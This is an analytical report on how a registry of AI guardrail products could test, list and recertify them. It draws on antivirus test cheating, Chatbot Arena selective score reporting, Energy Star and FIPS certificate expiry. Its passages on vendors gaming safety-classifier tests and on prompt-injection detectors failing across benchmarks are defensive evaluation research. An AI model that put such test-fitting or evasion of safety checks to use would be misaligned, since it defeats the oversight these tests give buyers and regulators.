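The vendor should not make the final decision about what the evaluation excludes. If Sieve's website mainly advertises protection for AI agents, a core-functionality rule would keep Sieve off the registry until a laboratory has tested it on retrieved documents.

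Sieve's statement gives rates, whereas a Common Criteria certificate records a pass. A profile for routers can name every permitted encryption method, and a laboratory can test them all, but nobody can list every harmful prompt. Patel considers it an open problem what a requirement for a machine-learning classifier should specify. A registry could set a minimum, such as a catch rate of 90% on direct requests. It would also have to publish the rates, because filters that catch 90% and 99% would both pass, although the first misses ten times as many harmful requests.

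## How vendors fit products to the test

Once a registry publishes catch rates or sets a minimum for entry, vendors have a reason to raise their numbers with the least effort. They can improve the product, but they can also build for the known test items, submit a special version, report only the best of many runs, or choose the easiest test. These last four tactics all take more work than buying GitHub stars, and each needs a different defence.

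### Building for the known test items

A 2009 US law set up payments to doctors and hospitals that adopt certified electronic health records. To get a product certified, a vendor had to pass tests run by an accredited body. Certified software had to be able to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its software. The department also alleged that the software kept an inaccurate log of users' actions and in some situations did not reliably check for drug interactions.

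The company and several of its staff settled in 2017 for $155 million. No court ruled on liability, so the claims remain allegations. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the case, rather than the certifying body. He sued on the government's behalf under a whistleblower law and received about $30 million. A tester would have exposed the shortcut by asking for one more drug code, picked at random.

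In 2015, testers caught a similar trick in antivirus software from the Chinese company Tencent. The laboratory AV-Test measured how much each product slowed down a computer running ordinary programs such as Acrobat Reader, and Tencent's results improved suspiciously from one month to the next. AV-Test's chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews that Tencent's scanner recognised the test programs by file name and skipped them (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*). The list of exempt names grew each month to match the next test. When the testers renamed the programs, the product slowed down considerably.

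Tencent's customers had the same exemptions in their copies, so testing the public version would not have revealed the problem. Malware with one of the exempt file names might also have escaped the scan.

A guardrail developer could do the same by storing public test prompts and flagging exact matches. Training on the test material is more ordinary and need not be dishonest. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined the published training data of PIGuard, which did well against prompt injections in BELLS-O. The data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, a public test that hides attackers' instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. BIPIA's attacks are split into a training half and a test half. Liu found none from the test half in PIGuard's data and calls this standard practice.

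PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the test half, with its threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. Liu then tried it on AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent working in settings such as a bank or a travel agency and hides attacks in what the agent's tools return. PIGuard caught 2.1% of those attacks at the same false alarm rate.

Memorised attack phrases don't seem to explain the difference. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the 62 attacks inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the inputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Detection seems to depend on whether the whole input looks like the training examples. A registry that only removes exact duplicates from its test would therefore leave most of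 the advantage in place.

### Submitting a special version

Qihoo 360, another Chinese antivirus company, sent testers a version of its product that most of its customers were not using. Three laboratories reported this in a 2015 joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. The product contained four detection engines. Every copy submitted for testing had an engine from the rival company Bitdefender turned on and Qihoo's own QVM engine turned off. As far as the laboratories could determine, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had QVM on and Bitdefender off. The laboratories' data suggested that these versions gave customers considerably less protection and probably more false alarms.

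The laboratories revoked all the certifications they had given Qihoo that year. Qihoo denied manipulation. It told the South China Morning Post, in *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, that it had clearly declared the configuration, and that it used its own engine in the public version because most users had phones with little computing power. The laboratories say Qihoo confirmed the difference only after several requests. Even if Qihoo did declare the configuration, buyers who saw the certificate had no way to know that it described settings they would have to turn on themselves.

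AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* page now has separate results for the default engine and for the combination of Avira and Bitdefender. An AI registry could do the same for a guardrail, with one listing for its default setting and another for any stricter setting the vendor wants to advertise.

A vendor could give a tester different settings from other customers more easily with a cloud guardrail than with antivirus software, because it can apply stricter settings to the tester's account alone, leaving no separate copy of the product for anyone to find. Antivirus laboratories found settings labelled with the names of test laboratories in products from Qihoo, Baidu and Tencent. They saw no significant advantage from the labels in Baidu's and Tencent's products and accepted those companies' explanations, but the labels show that a product can contain separate settings for a named tester.

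### Reporting only the best of many runs

A vendor can also get a better result from an unchanged product by repeating the test. Suppose a filter's true catch rate is 90% and each test uses 500 harmful prompts, drawn afresh. The standard error, which measures how much the result typically varies by luck, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points.

A single run averages 90%. The best of two runs averages 90.8%, the best of three 91.1%, and the best of ten about 92%, because the highest of ten random results tends to be about one and a half standard errors above the mean.

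A two-point gain can decide whether a product gets listed. If a registry requires 92%, this filter has about an 8% chance of passing in one run but a better than even chance of passing at least once in ten. Its best score from ten runs would also beat a single run by a product with a true catch rate of 91% about three times in four. A test with 5,000 prompts would reduce the average gain from ten runs to less than 0.7 points, but it would cost ten times as much.

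The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a vendor tries ten versions of a filter on the same 500 prompts, the versions will miss many of the same prompts, so luck raises the top score by less. Some versions may also really be better than others, and then the top score reflects both quality and luck.

The best-documented case in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a public ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several unreleased models in private and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. They could not see those models' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

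To measure the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of one of their models under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a company that could withdraw the lower score would have moved up four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their margins of error overlap slightly, so luck may account for part of this gap too.

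Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking and competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and their statistical argument does not depend on where they work. They also report that nothing guarantees that the version ranked on Chatbot Arena is the one the public can use, so a company could combine a special version with a selected score.

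### Choosing the easiest test

A vendor doesn't need to repeat a test if it can choose among several. Liu ran 15 prompt-injection detectors on three tests, each time setting the threshold to give 1% false alarms. For the third test, Liu added attacks to the product names in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The table gives the catch rates of four of the detectors.

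| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The makers of PIGuard, Sheltron and Horizon-Labs could each truthfully advertise a catch rate of at least 95%. Across all 15 detectors, rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean an identical order. A moderate relationship could have been missed with so few detectors, but a buyer still can't infer a detector's result on one benchmark from its result on the other.

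Deliberate selection of tests is hard to document, since a vendor need not mention the ones its product did badly on. Liu doesn't accuse anyone of it. But the choice of test can also mislead people who have no product to sell. Liu cites a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai that used parts of BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard was effective against injections hidden in outside data. In agents like those in AgentDojo, PIGuard would have missed nearly all such injections.

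The same problem affects tests of the models themselves. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks and found that the three with the widest coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. On one of them, R-Judge, a program that always answers "unsafe" would get an F1 score of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

Vendors can also choose which figure to report. *Gate AI* (2026), a guardrail vendor's paper, collected competitors' published results and found that the false alarm rate was the figure they gave least often. That rate can be the most damaging figure. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, including a message that a password had been updated. A typical task involves several such outputs, so an agent that stopped at every flag would have failed 59.8% of its tasks.

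In Common Criteria, a vendor can get a similar benefit by drawing a narrow evaluation boundary. The remedy is similar too. The operator can decide which tests each type of product must take and publish all the results, but vendors then know exactly which tests to prepare for. For a filter that protects agents, Liu's results suggest requiring at least two tests from different sources.

### An operator that did not test

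Vendors don't need any of these methods if the operator takes their word. In 2009, Energy Star, a US government programme that labels energy-efficient products, largely relied on manufacturers' word. That year, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested it with 20 invented products from four invented manufacturers. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme certified 15 of the products, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

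One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials later said that probably nobody had read its description because its energy figures were plausible. A "room air cleaner" appeared on its invented maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster attached. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Real companies found two of the invented firms on Energy Star's website and tried to buy from them.

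The difference between the certified and rejected products is instructive. For 16 of the 20, Energy Star did not require outside verification. It approved 14 of these and rejected none. It did require verification for the other four:

- The investigators claimed that a trade institute had tested their ventilating fan. Officials asked the institute, which had not, and rejected the fan.
- They rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from an accredited laboratory.
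- The air cleaner's form lacked a required laboratory file number. Officials asked by email whether the product met the standard, accepted "yes" as an answer and approved it.
- A string of decorative lights came with results from an invented laboratory, and the investigators never heard back.

A requirement for independent evidence worked when someone contacted the source of that evidence. To do the same, an AI registry would only need to send one email for each submission that names a laboratory.

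Energy Star officials told GAO that they were moving to stricter screening. Under a plan made in December 2009, during the investigation, approved laboratories and trade bodies would test products in most categories before certification. GAO did not examine the programme's checks on products already in shops, so its result applies only to admission. An AI registry could test itself the same way by paying someone to submit a few invented tools each year and counting how many are admitted.

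### Hidden and rotating test items

The obvious defence against building for known items is to keep the items secret. MLCommons does this in its benchmark of whether chat models give hazardous answers. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a pool of 24,000 prompts, randomly split in half between practice and the official test. A tenth of the practice prompts are public and developers can ask for the rest, but the official prompts are secret. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

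The identity of the AI models that grade the answers is secret too. A developer who knew it could run the same graders on its own model's answers, block every answer they rejected and get a perfect score, even though the graders make mistakes.

The main cost is a continuing supply of new prompts. MLCommons paid three suppliers and still left out expert attackers who adjust their prompts after each reply. An operator that rotates its prompts must also make sure the new set is about as hard as the old one, or a score of 90% will not be comparable from year to year.

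Keeping test prompts secret also does little against a product that has learned the test's style. PIGuard caught 97.9% of the attacks in both halves of BIPIA combined and 95.1% of those in the hidden test half alone. The hidden half was nearly as easy because both halves came from the same source. Splitting prompts at random, as AILuminate does, has the same weakness, so some of the hidden prompts should come from a separate source.

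Secret prompts may not stay secret after the first test. In *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (The Register, 2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, another antivirus tester, said it was "very difficult to keep anything secret" because Tencent's software sent so much data back to the company. To test a cloud guardrail, the tester has to send every prompt to the vendor's servers. Rules can forbid the vendor to examine or use those prompts. NIST, the US standards agency, bars participants in its generative AI challenges from examining the test data by hand or training on it, but a rule like this depends largely on the participants' honesty.

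Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that it was working with MLCommons, Singapore's AI safety institute and others to test one of its smaller Gemini models on confidential benchmarks in a "privacy-preserving environment". If such a system lets the tester use a model without revealing the prompts to its developer, the tester could reuse them on several products. Until such a system is available, a cautious operator should assume that a vendor has seen any prompt sent to its servers, and should use new prompts when testing that vendor again.

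### Buying the product anonymously

A tester can detect a special version by obtaining the product as an ordinary customer would. Downloading it from the vendor's website may not be enough, because Qihoo had also placed the Bitdefender configuration on seemingly public parts of its site. The tester needs the version that customers in the vendor's main market receive.

To test a cloud guardrail anonymously, a registry has to pay for a subscription under another name. Legal restrictions may be a greater obstacle. Young left commercial services out of the comparison of guardrails because their terms restricted adversarial testing. A registry can remove this obstacle by listing only products whose vendors permit anonymous tests.

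If a new account sends 2,000 harmful prompts in an afternoon, the vendor will soon work out that it belongs to a tester. The tester can instead send 200 of the prompts from the official test through the anonymous account, spread over several weeks and mixed with harmless ones. Because the official test recorded a verdict on every prompt, the tester can then compare the verdicts one by one. If the two accounts have the same version and settings, nearly all the verdicts should match. Twenty differences would need an explanation, even if the overall catch rate was the same. An honest vendor may have one, such as an update between the two tests.

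### Limiting runs and publishing them all

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena let each company test at most three private models at a time and publish every score permanently. In the earlier example, a limit of three runs would reduce the average gain from luck from about two points to 1.1. But because the recommended limit covers only simultaneous tests, a company could still test three models a month and have 36 results by the end of the year. A registry should limit the total number of tests for each product in a given period.

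A limit also slows honest vendors, who may need another test after fixing a fault. And it works only if the operator knows who is submitting. GAO's investigators passed as four manufacturers using only websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones.

Limits on how many models a vendor can submit also restrict how much test material it can collect, which matters when that material is useful for training. On Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues increased the share of users' prompts they received from 5.9% to 19.4% by submitting three models instead of one. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test that closely follows the Arena ranking rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

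Publishing every run deals with selection more directly, because a buyer who sees all ten results can average them and get about 90%. It adds almost nothing to the cost of testing, but it may discourage vendors from submitting unfinished versions, which Singh and colleagues accept there are good reasons to test. The operator also can't publish runs it doesn't know about. If the prompts are public, a vendor can run the test privately a hundred times and submit only the best result.

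An operator can avoid most of these difficulties by letting vendors practise as often as they like and then testing the version they choose once, on fresh prompts. In the example, the filter that scored 92% in its best practice run would on average score 90% in the official one. AILuminate has both a practice test and an official one. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can run the practice test online, and it closely approximates the official one. They can use the results internally but may not publish them under MLCommons' name. The method fails if vendors can also repeat the official run until they like the result.

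### Comparing old and new items

A product that has learned the test prompts should score lower on new ones, as Qwen3Guard did in Young's test. But its score may also fall because the new prompts are harder. An operator can largely rule out that explanation by writing all the prompts together and holding some back at random, as MLCommons did with AILuminate. A much higher score on the published prompts than on the reserved ones is then good evidence that the product has been fitted to the published ones.

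A small gap between the two catch rates may be due to chance. If a filter catches about 90% of 500 published prompts and 500 reserved ones, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about four points. And because the reserved prompts have the same style as the published ones, a product like PIGuard that has learned the style would pass the comparison.

Developers who know what was in their training data can do something similar without new prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) discloses that its guardrail's training data overlapped with several of the tests it reports. On one set of attacks, the guardrail caught 99.6% of a category affected by the overlap, and removing that whole category lowered its overall catch rate from 80.6% to 78.4%. On a Russian set, it missed only four attacks, but the paper warns that this is not an independent estimate because the model had seen part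 of the set. A registry could require this kind of disclosure on its submission form. This would take vendors little work, though it depends on their honesty and on good records of what they trained on.

### Checking a secret test

Outsiders cannot check hidden tests, which is a serious objection to using them. The operator may have labelled harmless prompts as harmful, or used a language model to write prompts in a style that one product recognises, as may have happened in the first run of BELLS-O. Its researchers could investigate because they had the prompts. A vendor that fails a hidden test has to accept the verdict or argue without seeing the evidence. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark with a public ranking, acknowledges that its private test set makes results harder to reproduce.

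The usual reply is to release the items after retiring them. Outsiders can then look for wrong labels, rerun the products and recalculate the scores. The operator can publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file before testing begins, to show that the released prompts are the ones it used. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one prompt would change the code.

Releasing retired prompts also has drawbacks. The operator needs a new set ready each time, and vendors will train on the old one, so scores on it soon stop being useful for comparing new products. More importantly, outsiders can't check the prompts until they are released. If a registry retires its prompts once a year, a labelling error could keep a good filter off the list for most of that year. An independent reviewer who sees the prompts in confidence before the first test could catch such an error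 earlier, though everyone else would have to trust the reviewer until the release.

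## Expiry and recertification: the record of cryptographic module validation

Even a fair test describes a product only as it was when tested. The vendor then releases new versions and attackers find new techniques, but the listing stays the same until the operator changes it. The CMVP, the American and Canadian scheme for validating encryption modules, puts an end date on every certificate. Its record shows how expiry dates can help buyers and how a slow review can make a certificate old before anyone can use it.

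### From algorithm test to certificate

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that does the encryption. It can be a software library, a chip or a whole device. The first tests are automatic and cover only the algorithms. NIST's server sends a set of inputs, the vendor or its laboratory runs the module's algorithms on them, and the server checks the outputs. The results for one version of the Go Cryptographic Module, used by programs written in the Go language, fill 3,366 rows. Its maintainer, Geomys, says this is because the module has many algorithms and runs in many environments.

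Before a federal buyer can accept a module that has passed these tests, an accredited laboratory must also test the module as a whole against FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard. NIST's *Validated Modules* warns that algorithm certificates alone do not mean a product meets the standard. The laboratory checks, for example, whether the module tests itself when it starts and whether it can erase its keys. It then sends its report to the CMVP with a signed letter recommending validation.

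NIST's *Modules In Process* describes what happens next. CMVP staff look briefly for problems the laboratory should fix before a full review. The module then waits until reviewers are free. They read the documents and send the laboratory a single set of comments, which it answers, sometimes after more testing. Once every comment is resolved, the CMVP and the laboratory make a final check, then the CMVP assigns a certificate number and publishes the entry.

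A certificate normally lasts five years. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* lists a "sunset date" of 12 November 2031 for the Go module and notes that the validation applies only when the module runs in its approved mode. Each certificate has one of three statuses.

| Status | Meaning | What a US federal agency may do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The certificate is within its life and meets current rules | Buy the module for new and existing systems |
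| Historical | The certificate is more than five years old, or a change of rules has overtaken it | Buy and use the module for existing systems, after weighing the risk, but not put it in new ones |
| Revoked | The validation is no longer valid | Not use the certificate to show compliance |

The middle status, "historical", is the most useful idea for an AI registry. A product with an old result isn't necessarily bad, and removing it from a running system can be riskier than keeping it. The "historical" status lets a registry operator tell buyers that the evidence is old without accusing the vendor of anything, and reserve a harsher status for tools with a serious flaw.

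Some modules rely on functions in another validated module. When the underlying module's certificate expires, the CMVP marks the dependent module Historical too, even if its own certificate has years left.

Expiry can prompt users to replace old code. Cisco Meraki's *FIPS 140-2 Sunsetting Notice* told customers that one of Cisco's encryption modules would reach its five-year limit on 5 January 2026, and recommended updating to firmware with a module validated under the newer standard. Customers who had ignored ordinary update notices for years might well act on one that affects compliance.

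### The end of FIPS 140-2

Certificates usually reach their five-year limits on different days. But every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate, however recent, was due to become Historical on 21 September 2026, because the two governments were replacing that version of the standard, which dated from 2001. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* had announced the date years earlier (the schedule on the same page gives 22 September). A module validated in September 2023 would therefore have been active for three years instead of five.

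*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published on 21 September, describes the FIPS 140-2 certificates as moving to Historical status that day. NIST's schedule does not give the number affected, which can only be guessed from other counts. NIST's description of the CMVP mentions more than 1,000 active modules. But *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) counted only 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December, so NIST probably wrote its description before the change. In July, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, put the number of FIPS 140-3 certifications at 614. If NIST's figure still held in July, roughly 400 or more FIPS 140-2 certificates were active two months before the deadline.

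The change did not mean anyone had found a fault in these modules. Agencies could keep using them and buy more for existing systems, but vendors could no longer use the certificates to sell products for new federal systems. In *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, Gervis (2025) told vendors a year ahead that it was already too late to begin their own validation. Gervis runs SafeLogic, which sells validated modules to companies in that position, but the review times support the warning.

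FedRAMP's advice to cloud providers shows how awkward the deadline was. A provider could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, but this might mean rebuilding much of its software. If it preferred to wait for its current module's successor to be certified, it could keep the Historical module or install the successor early. FedRAMP told providers to record either choice as an open vulnerability, so a provider that installed the successor early had to report one even if the only thing missing was a government reviewer's approval.

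A common expiry date is easy to announce, but it sends every vendor to the laboratories at the same time. An AI registry that tightens its criteria could let each listing run to its own expiry date and apply the new criteria at renewal. It would need a common deadline only if the old criteria had let dangerous products through.

### Where the time goes

Citing CMVP data, Gervis reports an average of 367 days for the government's part of the process under FIPS 140-2 and 542 days under FIPS 140-3, an increase of almost half. Gervis estimates that the whole process, including the laboratory's work, takes two to three years.

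The sec-certs database saves copies of the CMVP's list of modules in process, so one can track a single module over time. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network module covers 341 days, from June 2025 to May 2026.

| Stage | Who has to act | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | CMVP | 250 |
| Review | CMVP | 50 |
| Answering the reviewers' comments | Laboratory | 40 |
| Checking the answers | CMVP | 1 |
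| Final check | CMVP and laboratory | Less than 1 |

Almost three-quarters of the time passed before the review began. In sec-certs' saved copies of the list, a security module from Amazon Web Services waited even longer, 329 of 377 days, before a review that took only 25 days. Both totals are minimums, because the modules may have joined the list before the first saved copy.

Two modules can't show what is typical, and the position has changed since. FedRAMP counted 285 modules in government review in July 2026. By 30 November, according to NIST, there were 181. NIST's list gives the stage of 172 of them:

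- 69 were in review, the oldest since 30 July.
- 52 were back with laboratories that had comments to answer.
- 19 were with CMVP staff, who were checking such answers.
- 13 were waiting for a reviewer.
- 13 were with laboratories that had to correct their submissions before a review could begin.
- 6 were awaiting payment or a final check.

Of the 13 modules waiting for a reviewer, nine had waited less than five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025. Their laboratories may not have paid the fee that NIST requires before a review can start. The stage that took up most of the Intel module's year therefore seems much shorter now, although a list of modules still in the queue does not show how long each will take. More than a third of the modules were now waiting for a laboratory to act, and extra government reviewers would not speed those up.

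Certificate numbers give a rough idea of the CMVP's output. sec-certs' *Processing updates* lists certificate 5566 on 30 October, and Hurst's list includes certificate 5601, issued in November. If the CMVP numbers certificates in order, it issued at least 35 that month. At that rate, it would need about five months to clear the 181 modules, even if no new ones arrived.

More modules will certainly be validated. On 28 November, NIST listed 226 modules in laboratory testing, a few of which had been on the list since March 2024. Listing is voluntary, and NIST calls it a marketing service for vendors, so some modules may be further from completion than a buyer would assume.

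The two lists also show that a new version of a product can enter testing before the evaluation of the previous version is finished. At the end of November, the CMVP was still working on four submissions of Apple's encryption module for its "OS 26" generation of operating systems. Four submissions for OS 27 had been with a laboratory since October.

### Shorter certificates and automated evidence

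The CMVP has tried to reduce the backlog with interim validations, which involve a lighter review and last two years instead of five. The shorter term is sensible because a result that fewer people have checked should expire sooner. However, the CMVP may have to do some of the work it saved when the module comes back two years later. An AI registry could use the same approach for new tools, giving a six-month listing to a guardrail with only the vendor's own results and a one-year listing to one with an independent test. Each listing would have to show which kind of evidence supports it, or buyers would treat the two as equal.

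NIST is also trying to automate the review. In a status report from March 2026, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe the goal as tools that would let organisations test their own products against FIPS 140-3 and report the results directly to NIST. The same team's draft guide, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2026), followed in April and concedes that reviewers have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and with faster software releases. It describes structured, machine-readable test evidence, a standard method of submitting it, and a move from NIST's own computers to cloud services. Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services and several testing laboratories took part.

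atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* reports that a demonstration server for the project was running by May 2025 and that NIST was due to present a roadmap for adoption in April 2026. But a demonstration does not show how much time the tools will save in ordinary use. The Intel module spent 250 of its 341 days in a queue. Automation will shorten that wait only if it lets reviewers finish each module faster, for example by first catching the missing documents and inconsistent answers that now lead to comments.

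An AI registry can avoid repeating this history by requiring structured results from the start: the version, the settings, the number of prompts, and the verdict on each prompt. A program can then recalculate the catch rate and reject an incomplete submission within seconds. But automation doesn't remove the reasons to distrust tests that vendors run themselves, so someone still has to repeat a sample of those tests.

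### When a security fix costs a product its certificate

A certificate covers an exact version of a module, so when a vendor fixes a flaw, the certificate does not cover the repaired version. The buyer then has to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. NIST tells buyers to compare the version in the CMVP's entry with the one the vendor supplies. If they differ, NIST says, "the vendor is not offering a validated solution".

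By Hurst's account, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released version 3.5 in April 2025 with algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The certificate for its validated component followed in November 2026, about 19 months later. The certified version, 3.5.9, is newer than the original release, but federal customers still had to wait those 19 months for features that everyone else could use. Only 23 of the 854 records in Hurst's count covered either of the two main quantum-resistant algorithms.

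Even after the library is certified, the products that contain it still have to be updated. Many companies build OpenSSL into their own products, and each has to adopt the certified version, test its product and release it. Hurst points out that a customer who updates the copy on the computer may leave the copy inside an application untouched, and that one program can contain several versions. An AI application can have the same problem if its supplier built in an old copy of an open-source guardrail. The registry may list a newly tested version while the buyer is running one from the year before.

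The CMVP and vendors can ease the dilemma in several ways. For example, vendors can put the validated code in a small, separate component, as OpenSSL does, and fix the rest of the product without affecting the certificate. This is a legitimate use of a narrow boundary if the code inside it still performs the functions buyers care about.

Changed modules can also take shorter routes to validation. Under FIPS 140-2, scenario 3A let a vendor repair a publicly catalogued vulnerability and have the laboratory retest the parts the repair affected instead of repeating the whole evaluation. FIPS 140-3 has a similar route. These routes reduce the time a buyer spends without a valid certificate, but the repaired version still has to go through a laboratory and the CMVP.

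NIST's transition page lists scenario 3A among the submissions that do not change a certificate's sunset date. The laboratory has re-examined only one part of the module, so the evidence for the rest is no newer. Registries of AI safety tools should copy this rule. If a vendor fixes one way to bypass a guardrail's filter and a tester confirms the fix, the registry should add the new version to the listing but keep the same expiry date.

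Vendors can sometimes reuse a validation without changing the module. OpenSSL offers other companies a certificate in their own name for the unchanged version 3.5.9. To add another tested operating environment, a company has to make a separate submission. The CMVP also lets vendors and users declare, under certain conditions, that a module works in an environment the laboratory did not test. Hurst warns that such a module is still outside the tested configuration. For a guardrail, the equivalent would be a vendor's statement that a filter tested with one chat model works equally well with another. A listing could include that statement but should attribute it to the vendor and keep it separate from the test results.

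AI guardrails probably need fast recertification more than encryption modules do, because their developers may have to retrain them for each new kind of attack. A registry that took a year to list each improvement would favor the vendors who improved their products least.

A fast route also has risks, because retraining can affect behaviour far from the problem the developers meant to fix. A filter that learns to block a new kind of role-play may begin to block harmless fiction, or miss requests it used to catch. A laboratory can often work out which functions a small repair to an encryption library affects, but nobody can reliably do this for a retrained model. The short test should therefore sample every category in the original test, with harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

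### The OECD's two-year rule

Most current AI registries have no expiry dates. In the OECD catalogue, however, an entry lapses after two years without an update. This is reasonable for a directory, because there is a fair chance that an entry not updated for two years has a dead link or describes an abandoned project.

But the rule is based on when an entry was last edited, which doesn't show how old the evidence is. A developer who corrects a spelling mistake after 23 months can keep the entry for another two years without running any tests. The CMVP, by contrast, keeps the old sunset date when it accepts a repair. The rule would also remove a tool whose developer tested it every month but didn't think to edit its description, even though that tool is better tested than the first.

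A catalogue entry can be much newer than the tool it describes. TrustLLM, a benchmark for several aspects of language models' trustworthiness, including truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy, came out in January 2024 with results for 16 models. Its entry in the OECD catalogue dates from October 2026, so sorting by date places it among the newest tools, although few people still use the models in the original results. If nobody edits the entry, the two-year rule will keep it in the catalogue until October 2028, almost five years after the benchmark's release.

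TrustLLM may still be a useful benchmark, since people can run it on new models. But a single date can't show when a tool appeared, when its entry was last edited, and when it was last tested. A registry should list all three dates, with the tested version next to the test date. If nobody has tested the tool, the registry should state that instead of leaving the field blank.

The catalogue's own methods can also go out of date. Its explanation of how it collects new metrics still names Papers with Code, which its owner, Meta, closed in July 2025. Imported entries can remain after their source closes, so an operator needs to check its imports as well as the tools.

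### How often to retest

How quickly a tested version disappears depends on how often the vendor releases a new one. Suppose that releases arrive at random, once every three months on average, and that the registry tests the current version at the start of each cycle. Let a be the average number of releases per month, which is 1/3. The chance that no new version has appeared t months after a test is e^(−at). Averaged over a cycle of T months, the share of listings that match the version on sale is

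share = (1 − e^(−aT)) ÷ (aT)

With yearly tests, aT is 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and the share is (1 − 0.018) ÷ 4, or about 25%. The table gives the results for other cycles, with the number of tests a registry of 300 tools would need.

| Time between tests | Listings that match the version on sale | Tests per month for 300 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 5 |
| 2 years | 12% | 12.5 |
| 1 year | 25% | 25 |
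| 6 months | 43% | 50 |
| 3 months | 63% | 100 |
| 1 month | 85% | 300 |

The CMVP's five-year certificates would be nearly useless for a product that changes this often. At any time, 19 out of 20 listings would describe a version the vendor had already replaced. Even quarterly tests would leave more than a third of listings out of date.

The table assumes that results appear on the day of the test. A delay of d months multiplies the share by e^(−ad), the chance that no new version appears in that time. For quarterly tests, a one-month delay reduces the share from 63% to 45%, and a three-month delay reduces it to 23%. That is slightly worse than yearly tests with immediate results, at four times the cost. If a registry took as long as the CMVP took with the Intel module, only about 2% of its listings would match the version on sale on the day they appeared. An operator with a slow review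 should therefore speed it up before paying for more frequent tests.

The model is only an illustration, since real vendors may release on a regular schedule or make ten small changes in a week. A listing can also match the version on sale and still mislead if attackers have found new techniques since the test. Many releases do not affect detection. If only one in four affects it, *a* becomes 1/12, and the share of listings with a relevant test rises to 63% for yearly tests and 88% for quarterly ones.

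The table counts all tests equally, but the work involved depends on what a test includes. A program can send a guardrail several thousand prompts in an afternoon, so 100 automatic tests a month is realistic, provided the operator can afford new prompts. Skilled attackers are much harder to supply. The scope statement for the imaginary filter Sieve included five days of attempts by two testers, or ten working days. A hundred tests like that would take 1,000 working days each month, which is full-time work for about 50 people. Testing each tool this way once a year would still take about 12 or 13 people.

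A registry can therefore run the automatic part often and the human part once a year, with a separate date for each. It can also avoid testing the same product twice. Several listed tools may be the same open model under different names, as with the companies that put their own name on OpenSSL's certificate. If a vendor shows that its product uses the same model, instructions and threshold as one already tested, the registry can reuse the result and check a sample of verdicts to confirm the match.

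### Fixed dates and triggers

A registry can retest on a fixed schedule or when something makes the old result doubtful, such as a new release, a new underlying model or a new class of attack.

Testing each new release makes better use of the same budget than testing every tool quarterly. Three hundred tools with a release every three months produce 100 releases a month, so both schedules need the same number of tests. If each result takes a week, about 93% of listings will at any time match the version on sale when each release is tested, compared with 59% when tests are quarterly. A quarterly schedule misses versions that come out soon after a test, and more than a third of its tests repeat a version that hasn't changed. Those repeat tests have some value if the prompts are new.

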